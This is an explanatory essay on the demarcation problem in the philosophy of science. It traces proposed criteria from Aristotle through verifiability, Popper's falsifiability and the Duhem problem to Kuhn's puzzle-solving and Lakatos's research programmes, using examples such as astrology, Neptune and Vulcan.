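# Can science be defined? The debate over what separates research from other activity

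## The question and its terms

The demarcation problem is to find a criterion that separates science from non-science. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper, whose answer became the best known, named the problem in a short German text of 1933, but attempts to solve it go back at least to Aristotle. No criterion has won general agreement. *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that philosophers agree much more about particular cases. Those who agree that astronomy is a science and astrology is not still disagree about why.

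Other cases are harder. A particle physicist searches collision data for traces of a particle that a theory predicts. A historian compares two chronicles to work out what day a siege ended. A pure mathematician tries to prove a theorem about prime numbers. A mechanic working on a car that stalls only when the engine is warm replaces one part after another until the stalling stops. All four are trying to find something out, and all four will drop a guess that turns out wrong. English speakers call the physicist a scientist, hesitate over the mathematician, usually don't use the word for the historian and never use it for the mechanic. Yet the mechanic, who changes one thing at a time and watches the result, works much more like a laboratory experimenter than the mathematician does.

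The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "fact-finding practices" for all human practices that aim to discover how things are. These include the sciences, but also journalism, criminal investigation, a mechanic's search for a defect and hunters' tracking of animals. It is hard to say which further feature, if any, the sciences share and the mechanic's search lacks.

### Conditions and definitions

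Philosophers have usually wanted a definition of science to state conditions for counting as science. A necessary condition is a feature that everything in a class must have, and a sufficient condition is a feature that is enough by itself to place something in the class. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses elephants as an example. If all elephants have trunks, then a trunk is necessary for being an elephant, but it is not sufficient, since mastodons had trunks too. Some definitions give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. By tradition, Cockneys are all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a church in the City of London, so a person's birthplace determines whether they are a Cockney.

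A definition of science on the Cockney model would settle the four cases just as easily. But a single counterexample would refute it, either a science that lacks the defining feature, which shows that the feature is not necessary, or a non-science that has it, which shows that it is not sufficient. Wanting to find out how things are is plausibly necessary for science, but it is not sufficient, because the mechanic wants this too. Doing experiments is not necessary if mathematics and history count as sciences.

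Whether such a case refutes a definition depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates several kinds, three of which matter here. A descriptive definition reports how people already use a word, so a bad fit with usage is an objection to it. A definition can fit every actual case and still have possible counterexamples. If science were defined as whatever universities pay for, the definition might by luck match every existing science, but a university could start paying for astrology tomorrow. Philosophers generally want a definition that holds in possible cases too.

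A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a word. Anyone may decide that "raimex" means a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, and nobody can object that this is not what the word means.

Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it, falls between the two. It respects the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest, often for a particular purpose. The standard illustration comes from set theory. Mathematicians need ordered pairs to obey one principle: ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v. They define ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, in which {x} marks the component that comes first, and the principle follows. The definition also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is no part of the ordinary idea, but mathematicians accept this oddity because the definition gives them the principle they need. Hitchcock, in a book on definition, gives a more everyday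 example, in which the designer of a labour force survey must decide which people without paid work to count as unemployed.

A working definition is a modest kind of explication that people adopt for one purpose, without claiming that it captures the nature of the thing. A tax office, for example, may leave history out of its definition of research even if none of its officials believes that historians do no research. If the definition does what the office needs, the fact that historians do research does not refute it, though it would refute a claim about how people use the word.

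Writers on science also disagree, though seldom explicitly, about whether they are examining a word or a thing. John Locke illustrated the distinction with gold. People associate the name with something yellow, heavy and malleable, but those qualities follow from the metal's inner constitution, its real essence, which chemists had to discover. If science is like gold, some inner makeup explains why its results deserve trust, and ordinary usage could be wrong about whether a mathematician or a mechanic does science. Science may instead be a matter of convention, like being a Cockney, with no underlying nature to discover.

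### What the word "science" covers

Calling a claim "scientific" places it in a subject area and also credits it with epistemic warrant, the support that makes a belief reasonable to hold. Convention and historical accident largely determine which subject areas count as science. Arguments about the definition get heated partly because an astrologer who loses the label also loses a claim to be believed. A definition that tried to cover both subject area and warrant would become very complicated, and most philosophers have focused on warrant, so their definitions differ somewhat from ordinary speech.

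The ordinary meaning of "science" also varies between languages. In English it mainly covers the natural sciences and fields thought to resemble them, which include sociology but not the study of literature. The German "Wissenschaft" covers every academic discipline, including the humanities, and Cicero's Latin "scientia" was closer to the German word than to the English, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*.

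The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pseudoscience gives two arguments for the broad sense of "science", which covers all the disciplines that seek knowledge by critical inquiry. One is that Holocaust deniers falsify history by methods that resemble those creationists use to falsify biology, so a definition that covered only one of the two would miss what is wrong with both. The other is that the disciplines now depend on each other, as when historians rely on laboratory analysis of archaeological finds. The first argument seems stronger, because disciplines can depend on each other without being the same kind of thing.

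This choice strongly affects which fields count as science, as a short paper by the physicist Pierre Hohenberg shows. *What is Science?* (Hohenberg, 2010) quotes a definition from the US National Academy of Sciences that refers to using evidence to build "testable explanations and predictions of natural phenomena". Prime numbers are not natural phenomena on most accounts, so this definition excludes mathematics, and it probably excludes history too. Hohenberg's own clearest example of science is elementary arithmetic, and he excludes medicine and technology.

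He gets there by distinguishing two meanings of the word. Science with a small "s" is what scientists do, and Science with a capital "S" is the body of knowledge that eventually comes out of their work, which belongs to nobody and contains no contradictions. The capital letter has not caught on, but the distinction is common, and the activity of producing new knowledge has its own name, research. A criterion that suits the body of knowledge may not suit the activity. It is fair to expect a textbook to be free of contradictions, but strange to expect this of a community whose members are still arguing. A careful experiment that finds nothing is research, even if it never appears in a textbook. The activity and the body of knowledge are still connected, since people usually value research because it yields reliable knowledge.

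"A science" means a particular field, such as biochemistry or astronomy, and there are many. "Science" without the article means the one kind of knowledge or inquiry of which these fields are examples. Pseudosciences exist only as separate fields, because astrology and homeopathy share no body of results, whereas biochemists and astronomers rely on the same physics.

Philosophers also differ over what kind of thing should be judged scientific or unscientific. It could be a single statement, such as the claim that a vaccine causes autism. Popper mostly judged theories. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who revised Popper's account, judged research programmes, which are series of theories that replace each other over time. Others have judged whole disciplines or single inquiries. In 1993 the philosopher A. A. Derksen proposed judging the person, arguing that only people can have pretensions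 to science. Settle had already offered a reason not to do this in 1971, arguing that a magician in a society without writing may be quite as rational as a modern scientist, but lacks institutions in which colleagues criticise each other's work.

A judgment made at one level, such as that of a single statement, may not hold at another, such as that of a whole doctrine. A creationist book, for example, may describe the structure of DNA correctly even though its doctrine is unsound. Nobody has shown that one level is basic and the others follow from it, so two philosophers who seem to disagree about the criterion for science may be judging different things.

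Several kinds of activity and belief fall outside science or short of it. Non-science is everything that is not science, including respectable activities such as carpentry and poetry. Bad science is science done poorly, as when a biochemist mistakes a fault in her experiment for a property of a protein. Pseudoscience is doctrine that lacks scientific support but that its promoters present as science or as the best available knowledge. Much of the writing on demarcation deals only with pseudoscience, which is an easier task than defining science because a rule could separate astronomy from astrology without applying to carpentry.

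### Aristotle's certainty and causes

The oldest definition of science that philosophers still discuss is Aristotle's. In *Posterior Analytics*, he holds that we have scientific knowledge of a fact when we know its cause, know that it is the cause of that fact and no other, and the fact could not be otherwise. He adds that the conviction of someone with such knowledge "must be unshakable".

For Aristotle, scientific knowledge comes from demonstration, a deduction from premises that are true, need no proof, are better known than the conclusion, and give its cause. Many of his examples come from geometry. Someone might prove separately that the angles of equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles add up to two right angles. Her proofs would cover every triangle, but by Aristotle's standard she would still lack scientific knowledge of the fact. She would not have shown that it holds of triangles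 because they are triangles. Some of his contemporaries objected that the premises would themselves need demonstration, and so on without end. He replied that the chain stops at first premises, which we know by means other than demonstration.

Of the four people at work, only the mathematician comes close to meeting this standard. The historian fails because Aristotle excludes from scientific knowledge anything that is true but could have been otherwise, and the siege could have ended a day later. The mechanic does find a cause, but the fault need not have occurred. The physicist's laws may hold of necessity, but the standard also requires unshakable conviction, which a good physicist probably would not have.

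Medieval scholars nonetheless built on this theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Demonstration* likens their commentaries to the modern philosophy of science. They had trouble applying its demand for causes to astronomy. Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, calculated the positions of the planets with epicycles (small circles whose centres travel along larger circles) and eccentrics (circles not centred on the earth). Aristotle had instead described nested physical spheres, all centred on the earth, that pass their motion inward from one to the next. *Cosmology and Epistemology* (Omodeo and Tupikova, 2016) describes how universities came to teach "physical" and "mathematical" astronomy separately, with only the physical kind supposed to give causal explanations. In twelfth-century Spain, the philosopher Averroes complained that Ptolemy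 had given up physical plausibility for ease of calculation. By the test of causes, then, the most successful astronomy of the age was a technique for computing angles and fell outside science.

Ptolemy's answer relied on Aristotle's other criterion. In the preface to the *Almagest*, his treatise on astronomy, he calls physics and theology "guesswork" and says that only mathematics gives sure knowledge. Each side could therefore accuse the other of failing half of the definition. But Ptolemy's claim to certainty was weaker than his preface suggests. Tolsa Domènech (2019), in *Ptolemy’s Philosophy*, a review of Jacqueline Feke's book on him, notes that he admits elsewhere that his models cannot agree completely with observation.

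The view of Ptolemy as a mere calculator is also somewhat oversimplified. Gardner, in *Realism and Instrumentalism in Pre-Newtonian Astronomy*, accepts that most astronomers from about Ptolemy's time to that of Copernicus wanted planetary theory only for predicting where planets appear in the sky, but he finds that Ptolemy himself was ambivalent. Ptolemy treats epicycles and eccentrics as interchangeable and, for the sun, picks whichever is simpler, which makes little sense if he thinks that one of them physically exists. But he also uses his model of the moon to work out its distance, between 33 and 64 earth radii, and from that the distance of the sun, 1,210 earth radii. He does this even though the model implies that the moon should look about twice as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, which it plainly does not. He also argues from the physical nature of the heavens. So the Aristotelians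 had a real basis for their verdict, but Ptolemy did have an interest in physics.

The demand that science explain causes had become hard to defend, since it shut out the people with the best predictions. It became harder to defend when Newton published a law of gravity and declined to guess at gravity's cause.

In the 1830s William Whewell, the Cambridge scholar who wrote the leading history and philosophy of the sciences of his day, still thought that science discovers necessary truths. Many natural scientists shared that confidence until the middle of the century, then lost it for several reasons. Charles Darwin tried to explain the origin of human ideas by evolution, and if our basic ideas are products of evolution, they may seem compelling without being true. Over his career, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz moved from claiming certain knowledge of nature towards treating its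 laws as hypotheses. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the word fallibilism for the view that no belief is so well supported that it could not be false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject explains. In the twentieth century Newton's theory of gravity, which had been physics' best candidate for certainty, turned out to be a very good approximation.

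Fallibilism was already an old idea when scientists came to accept, in the nineteenth century, that their own best results might be wrong. The sceptics of Plato's later Academy held a version of it, and Cicero, who belonged to their school, wrote that he feared assenting too quickly to something false.

Larry Laudan, the American philosopher who declared the demarcation problem dead in 1983, thought this finished the old approach. If scientific claims are fallible like all others, certainty cannot distinguish science from mere opinion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on demarcation replies that certainty was never needed, because it is enough that argument and evidence support some opinions far better than others. That seems right, and it rules out astrology. It helps less with the four people at work, because support comes in degrees. A mechanic who has replaced the part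 and watched the engine run warm for a week may have better grounds for her conclusion than the physicist has for hers about the particle. Those who still wanted a sharp line after giving up on certainty mostly looked for it in the scientist's method.

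## Science as what can be tested

During the 1920s a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists who became known as the Vienna Circle met regularly in Vienna to discuss what the new logic and physics meant for philosophy. They thought much traditional philosophy was meaningless rather than false, and wanted a test to show this. Around 1930 they settled on verifiability, by which a statement outside logic and mathematics has meaning only if someone could, at least in principle, verify it by experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the idea by contrasting claims about where an ordinary object is, which anyone can check by going there, with claims about the fundamental nature of causation, which nobody can check.

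The Circle used verifiability to target metaphysics, meaning claims about reality that no experience could settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was not meant to separate science from pseudoscience, though later writers often present it that way. As a definition of science, it is both too narrow and too broad. "All ravens are black" covers every raven that has lived or will live, so no number of black ravens entails it. The laws of physics have the same form, so the Circle's test would class them as metaphysics. "The Earth is flat" passes the test even though observation has shown it to be false, because we can describe voyages and photographs that would verify it.

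The Vienna Circle could accept that "the Earth is flat" is meaningful, since a false statement still has a meaning. But requiring verification also made the laws of physics meaningless, which was a more serious problem, because no one can verify a universal law. Moritz Schlick, who led the group, proposed that laws are not statements but instructions for forming statements. Popper replied in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934) that the positivists, "in their anxiety to annihilate metaphysics, annihilate natural science along with it". The requirement also makes some meaningful statements meaningless when they are negated. One white raven would verify "there is a raven that is not black", but nobody can verify its negation, "all ravens are black".

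### Popper's criterion

Popper lived in Vienna and argued with members of the Circle without belonging to it. He noticed that no set of observations entails a universal law but a single observation can contradict one, and he based his criterion on that asymmetry.

Popper's exact definition of falsifiability relies on basic statements. A basic statement reports an observable fact at a particular place and time, for example that a white raven is sitting in a certain cage in the New York zoo. Any such report counts, whether true or false, as long as it does not contradict itself. Popper called the basic statements that contradict a theory its potential falsifiers. A theory is falsifiable if and only if it has at least one potential falsifier, and a consistent theory belongs to empirical science if and only if it is falsifiable. A falsifiable theory need not be false, and nobody needs to have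 the equipment to test it, because the definition requires only that the theory logically contradict some possible report.

Popper required a scientific theory to rule out something that somebody could observe. He considered a looser definition, which would count a theory as empirical if it helps us deduce particular facts from other particular facts. But "every event has a cause" would then qualify, because combined with "a catastrophe is happening here" it implies "this catastrophe has a cause". No observation could contradict that conclusion, since a cause may always be hidden.

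Popper restates the law of conservation of energy as "there is no perpetual motion machine". A report that such a machine is running in a particular workshop would contradict the law. In his view, the more a law rules out, the more it tells us about the world.

The claim "there are atoms" is not testable by itself. Finding no atoms in one place does not contradict it, because there may be atoms elsewhere and nobody can search the whole universe. Popper accepted that this looked awkward, since chemists had predicted the existence of elements with certain atomic numbers. He answered that a bare claim of existence becomes testable as part of a richer theory. Attempts to find element 72, hafnium, failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Similarly, "there are atoms" rules out many results once someone adds figures for their size and mass. The particle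 physicist's claim that a new particle exists also has to be part of a richer theory to be testable.

A problem with this answer is that if an unfalsifiable statement can count as scientific because of the statements it is joined to, so can one that contributes nothing. "All ravens are black and every event has a cause" is falsifiable because one white raven would contradict it, but the claim about causes plays no part in that test. Popper admitted that there is no hard and fast rule for removing such statements from a theory.

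Some horoscopes can be tested and others can't. "You will face a challenge this month" fits almost any month, but an uneventful Tuesday would disprove "you will break your left leg on Tuesday." In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) accused astrologers of making their prophecies so vague that they could explain away any failure.

Mathematical theorems do not meet the standard of testability, because no observation could contradict a statement such as "there are infinitely many prime numbers". If someone adds two drops of water to two others and gets a single puddle, this does not refute 2 + 2 = 4. Geometry becomes testable when physicists read "straight line" as "light ray", but then it is a theory about light. Popper intended this result, because he wanted to separate empirical science from mathematics and logic as well as from metaphysics.

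Three of the four people in the opening example pass this test, because the physicist's theory, the historian's date for the end of the siege and the mechanic's guess that a certain part fails when hot all rule out something observable. The mathematician fails, despite being the only one of the four who came close to meeting Aristotle's standard.

### What the criterion was for

Popper called his criterion a proposal for a convention and did not claim to have discovered the essence of science. He asked readers to judge it by whether it cleared up problems in the theory of knowledge. That makes it an explication in Carnap's sense, to be judged by how well it serves its purpose, but Popper gave different accounts of that purpose.

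In 1933 Popper wanted to separate empirical science from metaphysics, and in his book the following year he also separated it from mathematics and logic. Neither text mentions pseudoscience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a later lecture, however, Popper said that he had been trying since 1919 to distinguish science from pseudoscience. As a student he had noticed that followers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler saw confirmation of their theories everywhere. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both by saying that each man felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to act. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would seem to shift by a definite amount, and the photographs that Arthur Eddington's expedition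 took during the 1919 eclipse might have shown no shift.

Popper told this story long afterward. A note in Popper (1957) dates the lecture to the summer of 1953, and the philosopher of physics John Norton, annotating the text, titles its opening "Creating the creation myth of a great discovery". Norton may be too suspicious, because Popper's 1934 book already remarks that psychoanalysts often give in to the temptation to rescue their theory from refutation. But the change of aim affects how much the hard cases matter. Popper thought well of some metaphysics and believed speculative atomism had helped science, so he could call "there are atoms" metaphysical without disparaging it. Excluding that statement from science would be absurd if everything excluded were pseudoscience.

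Popper's verdict on Darwin shows how hard the criterion can be to apply. In 1976 he wrote that Darwinism was not a testable theory but "a metaphysical research program". If "the fittest" means the organisms that survive, then "the fittest survive" comes close to a tautology, which no observation could contradict. He did not want biologists to abandon Darwinism, because he thought it helped them find detailed problems and recognize acceptable solutions. Evolutionary scientists replied that he had misdescribed the theory, which has produced many predictions that held up in the field and the laboratory. For instance, a biologist can predict that dark moths will outlast pale ones on soot-blackened trees because birds find them harder to see, and the prediction would be wrong if the pale moths did better.

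In a 1977 lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, Popper retracted his view that natural selection was a tautology and said that the theory was testable, though difficult to test. The NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, quotes the retraction in a reply to the creationist Duane Gish. In it, Popper counted himself "among the culprits" who had called the theory a tautology. *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (Matt, 2010) reproduces a further passage in which Popper says he still believes natural selection works as a research programme. Popper changed his mind about the theory but kept his criterion. A criterion that depends only on logical form ought to give one answer, yet Popper reached two. The likely reason is that "natural selection" can mean either a nearly empty slogan or a large body of specific claims about moths,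 finches and bacteria.

### The Duhem problem

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To derive an observation O from a hypothesis H, they need auxiliary assumptions A, such as assumptions about how the instruments work or which other forces are present. In symbols, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

(H ∧ A) → O

If O fails to appear, logic allows only this conclusion:

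¬(H ∧ A), which is equivalent to ¬H ∨ ¬A

When a prediction fails, either the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, and the failure does not show which. Popper also wrote that a false consequence refutes the whole system that implies it, and that an investigator often has only "scientific instinct" to help guess which part to change.

By the 1840s Uranus had plainly strayed from its predicted path. The prediction relied on Newton's laws of motion and gravity, and also on the assumption that astronomers knew of every body that noticeably affected the planet's path. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

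Mercury also departed from Newton's predictions. The point of its orbit nearest the sun advances faster than his theory implies, by about 43 seconds of arc a century on the modern figure. In 1859 Le Verrier again kept H and proposed that unseen matter was orbiting inside Mercury's path. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but never found it. In 1915 Einstein derived the 43 seconds from general relativity without an extra planet, so this time H was wrong. Le Verrier could not have known from logic alone that his two cases would end differently.

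Popper's rule for such situations was that a new auxiliary assumption is acceptable only if it makes the system more testable. As an example of a bad one, he gave George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's suggestion that bodies contract as they move through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. The contraction explained why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. In 1934 Popper wrote that this suggestion had no falsifiable consequences. He later added a note admitting that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had shown this was wrong, though he still thought the contraction hypothesis less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

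Proposing Neptune was scientific under this rule because Le Verrier's planet had to be in a particular part of the sky. Proposing Vulcan was scientific for the same reason, but the rule doesn't specify how many failed searches it should take to count against Newton's theory. Astronomers kept the theory for half a century with Mercury's orbit unexplained, which seems reasonable given how well it worked elsewhere.

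Duhem's point also makes "falsifiable" harder to define. A potential falsifier of Newton's theory has to contradict it without additional premises. Popper can include some premises in the falsifying report itself, such as where the planets were when the observations began. He cannot include "no unknown body is pulling on Uranus", because this denies that such a body exists anywhere, which is a universal claim and not a report of an observable fact at one place and time. Strictly, then, no observed path of Uranus contradicts Newton's laws alone. Popper could reply that the criterion applies to whole systems of theory and assumptions. That seems right, but it also allows a system to count as falsifiable when it includes a claim that adds nothing to its predictions.

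### Too strict and too lenient

Critics have complained both that the criterion excludes real science and that it admits doctrines everyone has good reason to reject.

Popper's criterion excludes more than mathematics and bare claims of existence. No observation can contradict "every metal melts at some temperature", because a metal that stays solid at 3,000 degrees may melt at 4,000, and nobody can verify the claim for every metal either. Claims about probability are a larger problem, because much of physics, genetics and medicine consists of them. "This coin lands heads half the time" is logically compatible with a hundred heads in a row, however unlikely that run is. Popper knew this, and relied on an extra rule about when scientists should reject a statement of probability. With the rule these fields count as science, but a statement's logical form is no longer enough to determine whether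 it is scientific. Hansson, who surveyed articles in *Nature*, likewise concluded that the criterion excludes legitimate work.

The opposite complaint is that pseudosciences can be falsifiable too. Popper's favourite example of a pseudoscience was astrology, but some astrologers make definite claims, and researchers have tested them. In a trial that Shawn Carlson published in 1985, astrologers tried to match people's birth charts to their personality profiles and did about as well as chance. Several critics have pointed out that researchers have thoroughly refuted most pseudosciences, which would be impossible if they were unfalsifiable. The claim that the Earth is flat can be falsified as well as verified, and so can parts of creationism, although lawyers successfully used Popper's criterion against creationists in an American court in 1981.

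Classing astrology as empirical is a plain failure if Popper's criterion is meant to separate science from pseudoscience. But it is the right result if the aim is only to separate empirical claims from metaphysical ones, because astrology does make claims about what happens.

Popper also held that testability comes in degrees, which suggests that science might be the more testable end of a scale. He could not measure the degree by counting potential falsifiers, because every falsifiable theory has infinitely many. He therefore called theory x more testable than theory y if F(x), the set of x's potential falsifiers, contains all of F(y) and something more. For example, "all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in circles" is more testable than "all planets move in circles". For theories without metaphysical parts, x is more testable than y only when x entails y.

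The definition cannot rank two theories by testability when neither entails the other. Take the theories "all planets move in circles" and "all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in ellipses", where a circle counts as a special kind of ellipse. A planet on a stretched ellipse would refute only the first, and a comet on an egg-shaped orbit only the second, so neither theory's class of falsifiers contains the other's. Laudan objected that testability can be compared only when one theory entails the other, as part of his argument that nobody would find a criterion of demarcation.

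He was not quite right, because Popper had a second method of comparing how testable hypotheses are, based on how many observations it takes to refute them. Refuting the hypothesis that an orbit is a circle takes at least four observed positions, while refuting the hypothesis that it is a parabola takes at least five, so the circle hypothesis is more testable even though neither entails the other. But this comparison works because both hypotheses concern points on the same kind of graph. Popper defined the measure relative to a field of comparable observations, and it is hard to see what field astronomy shares with psychoanalysis, or chemistry with astrology.

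Even a complete ranking of theories by testability would not show which ones deserve belief. By either of Popper's methods, "all planets move in circles" is more testable than "all planets move in ellipses", but it is false. Popper thought that Johannes Kepler discovered the elliptical orbits partly because he started with circles, which were easy to refute. That is a good reason to try a highly testable theory first.

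### From statements to conduct

Popper knew that people had tested and refuted some of the doctrines he called pseudoscientific. In 1974 he replied that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters break "the methodological rule that we must accept falsification". His main example was Marxism. He thought Marx's early account of the coming revolution was testable and turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

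Popper's 1934 book already divides the requirement of falsifiability into a logical part, which he thought quite definite, and a methodological part, which "can hardly be made quite precise", so he did not invent this answer to meet the objection. He wrote there that however scientific classical mechanics may be, people who defend it dogmatically take the opposite of the attitude a scientist should have. Anyone who declares that a statement needs no further tests has, in his phrase, retired from the game.

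Still, the reply shifts the criterion from statements to people's readiness to give them up. A statement such as "Those born under Leo are more outgoing than those born under Virgo" has the same logical form whether an astrologer prints it or a psychologist tests it. Near the end of his life, Popper insisted again that falsifiability concerns only the logical structure of sentences. If so, only the rule of conduct can exclude astrology.

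That rule, applied without exception, would have required Le Verrier to give up Newton's theory in 1846, a few months before Neptune was discovered. It is also very broad. A mechanic follows it when she replaces a part, finds that the engine still stalls and drops her guess. A mathematician, whom the logical criterion excluded, follows it when a colleague finds a gap in her proof and she withdraws it. Popper came close to accepting this breadth in his 1959 preface, where he described stating a problem clearly and examining proposed solutions critically as the method of all rational discussion, including philosophy. The rule therefore does not separate science from philosophy or car repair, though it does separate critical inquiry from dogma, which may well be the more important distinction.

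Popper also wrote in the same preface that we ought to try as hard as we can to overthrow our own solutions. Few of us do, he thought, but "other people, fortunately, will supply the criticism for us". A stubborn scientist may then do little harm if her colleagues are free to attack her theory and have a reason to. Whether her work is scientific would then depend at least as much on them as on her.

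## Science as a community's way of working

Some philosophers have tried to distinguish science by what a whole group does over years or decades. The American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn defended such a view at a London colloquium in 1965, with Popper in the chair. His paper and the replies to it appeared in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970).

### Solving puzzles

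Kuhn objected that Popper had described all of science as if it were like its rare upheavals. The 1919 eclipse expedition could have refuted a whole theory of gravity, but most researchers never run a test like that. A chemist tests a guess that a sample contains the salt of a rare earth, or a physiologist tests a guess that one ingredient of the feed is making her rats fat. If the guess fails, colleagues don't blame chemistry or physiology but conclude that the researcher hasn't solved the problem yet. Kuhn called this everyday work normal science. He called its problems puzzles because, like crosswords, they test the solver's ingenuity, while accepted theory supplies the rules and the assurance that there is a solution.

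Puzzle-solving requires a group whose members agree on what counts as a solution. Kuhn thought that a field becomes a science when its members stop arguing about fundamentals and start solving puzzles, as Greek mathematicians and astronomers had done by the Hellenistic period, the three centuries after Alexander the Great. Popper had praised the critical debates of the early Greek philosophers as the only practicable way to expand knowledge, and Kuhn said he was reversing this view. He believed that philosophers and many social scientists were outside science because they still debated fundamentals. He also warned against expecting a sharp criterion for what counts as science.

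Kuhn used astrology as his test case. Popper had criticized astrologers for being vague, but Kuhn pointed out that many of their recorded predictions had plainly failed, and that astrologers admitted it. They reasonably blamed poor astronomical tables and the fact that few people knew the exact moment of their birth, since a small error in either could spoil a forecast. Doctors and weather forecasters still explain their failures in much the same way.

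Kuhn distinguished astronomy from astrology by what practitioners could do after a failed prediction. An astronomer who had predicted a planet's position wrongly could recheck old observations, make new ones or adjust an epicycle, and then see whether the next prediction was better. An astrologer who had promised long life to a client who soon died faced too many possible sources of error, most of them beyond his knowledge or control, and learned nothing he could use to improve astrology. In Kuhn's terms, the astrologer had no puzzles to solve, although he had rules to apply. Ptolemy, Tycho Brahe and Kepler practised both astronomy and astrology, so the difference can't lie in the practitioners' character or intelligence. Kuhn held that without puzzles, astrology could not have become a science even if the stars really had controlled human lives.

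Popper replied that astrologers do solve puzzles, so Kuhn would have to accept astrology as a science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper took puzzles to be "minor problems which do not affect the routine". Astrologers had those, for example when a client wasn't sure of his hour of birth. But Kuhn meant only problems that practitioners can fail at in a way that helps them do better, so this part of Popper's reply mostly doesn't address Kuhn's argument.

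Popper also complained that Kuhn had replaced a rational criterion with a sociological one, and this objection was stronger. Suppose astrologers had agreed that a horoscope is correct whenever three senior astrologers independently draw up the same one. They would have had definite problems and an agreed test of success, and a novice could have learned from her failures, all without anyone finding out whether horoscopes come true. Astronomy avoids this problem because planets move the same way whatever astronomers agree on. Kuhn's criterion would need to include some such outside check, defined loosely enough to admit mathematics.

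The mechanic with the stalling car is also a problem for Kuhn. She takes the theory of engines for granted, knows what would count as success, and if the car still stalls, she gets the blame rather than the theory. Kuhn classed astrology with the crafts, along with medicine and engineering as practised until the nineteenth century, because their shared theory was too thin to turn a failure into a research problem. That description doesn't fit modern car repair. Most chemists doing normal science don't revise chemistry, so Kuhn would struggle to exclude mechanics on the grounds that they hardly ever revise the theory of engines after a repair.

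### Research programmes

Lakatos accepted that scientists hold on to theories despite contrary evidence, but he wanted a standard that didn't depend on what a group agreed on. In his paper in Lakatos and Musgrave, he proposed judging a series of theories instead of a single one. Scientists produce each new theory in the series by adding to the previous one or reinterpreting part of it to deal with an anomaly, an observation that the previous theory failed to explain. The new theory also keeps whatever part of the previous one's content nobody has refuted.

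Lakatos called a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that was improbable or even impossible given earlier knowledge. Predicting that the next swan will be white doesn't count, since everyone already expected that. The series is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these new predictions. He called a series progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it doesn't.

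He was less consistent about which series count as science. In 1970 he rejected a series as pseudoscientific only if it was not even theoretically progressive. But in *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), a talk for BBC radio, he treated "degenerating" and "pseudoscientific" as the same thing. The two rules give different results for Le Verrier's proposed planet Vulcan. Adding Vulcan to Newton's theory yielded a new prediction, which failed, so the step was degenerating. That makes it pseudoscientific by the 1973 rule but not by the 1970 rule. The earlier rule seems better, since Le Verrier had reasoned the same way when he found Neptune.

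Lakatos also noticed that a scientist could meet his conditions by cheating. A physicist could add an unrelated claim about the boiling point of some oil to a theory of gravity, confirm the claim and call the result progress. To prevent this, Lakatos required that an addition be connected to the theory by more than the word "and". He conceded that this requirement again depends on a judgment about simplicity, which he had hoped to avoid. Popper had faced much the same problem with falsifiable statements that include irrelevant claims.

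What holds a series together is a research programme. It has a hard core of claims that its members decide not to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they change when predictions fail. They also share a plan, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic, for building better and better models. Newton's programme was his favourite example. Its hard core consisted of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and Lakatos described the early work as a sequence of models:

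1. Newton began with one planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun that was also a point. From this he derived the inverse-square law for Kepler's ellipse.
2. His own third law ruled this model out, because the planet must pull on the sun as well. So he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity.
3. He added more planets, each attracted by the sun but not by the others.
4. He replaced the points with balls, since a mass at a point would have infinite density. The mathematics was hard, and by Lakatos's account it delayed the publication of the *Principia* by more than ten years.
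5. He let the balls spin and wobble, then let the planets pull on each other, and only at this stage began to look more anxiously at the observations. Later he gave the planets bulges.

No conflicting observation prompted Newton's early changes to his models. He knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so he would have learned little from a refutation of any one of them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that scientists make guesses and keep them until observations refute them. The actual history may have been less tidy, though. Lakatos recommended that historians first write a "rational reconstruction" and then compare it with what happened, and Hans Reichenbach, an earlier philosopher of science, had instead attributed Newton's delay to a wrong figure for the size of the Earth, which made theory and observation disagree.

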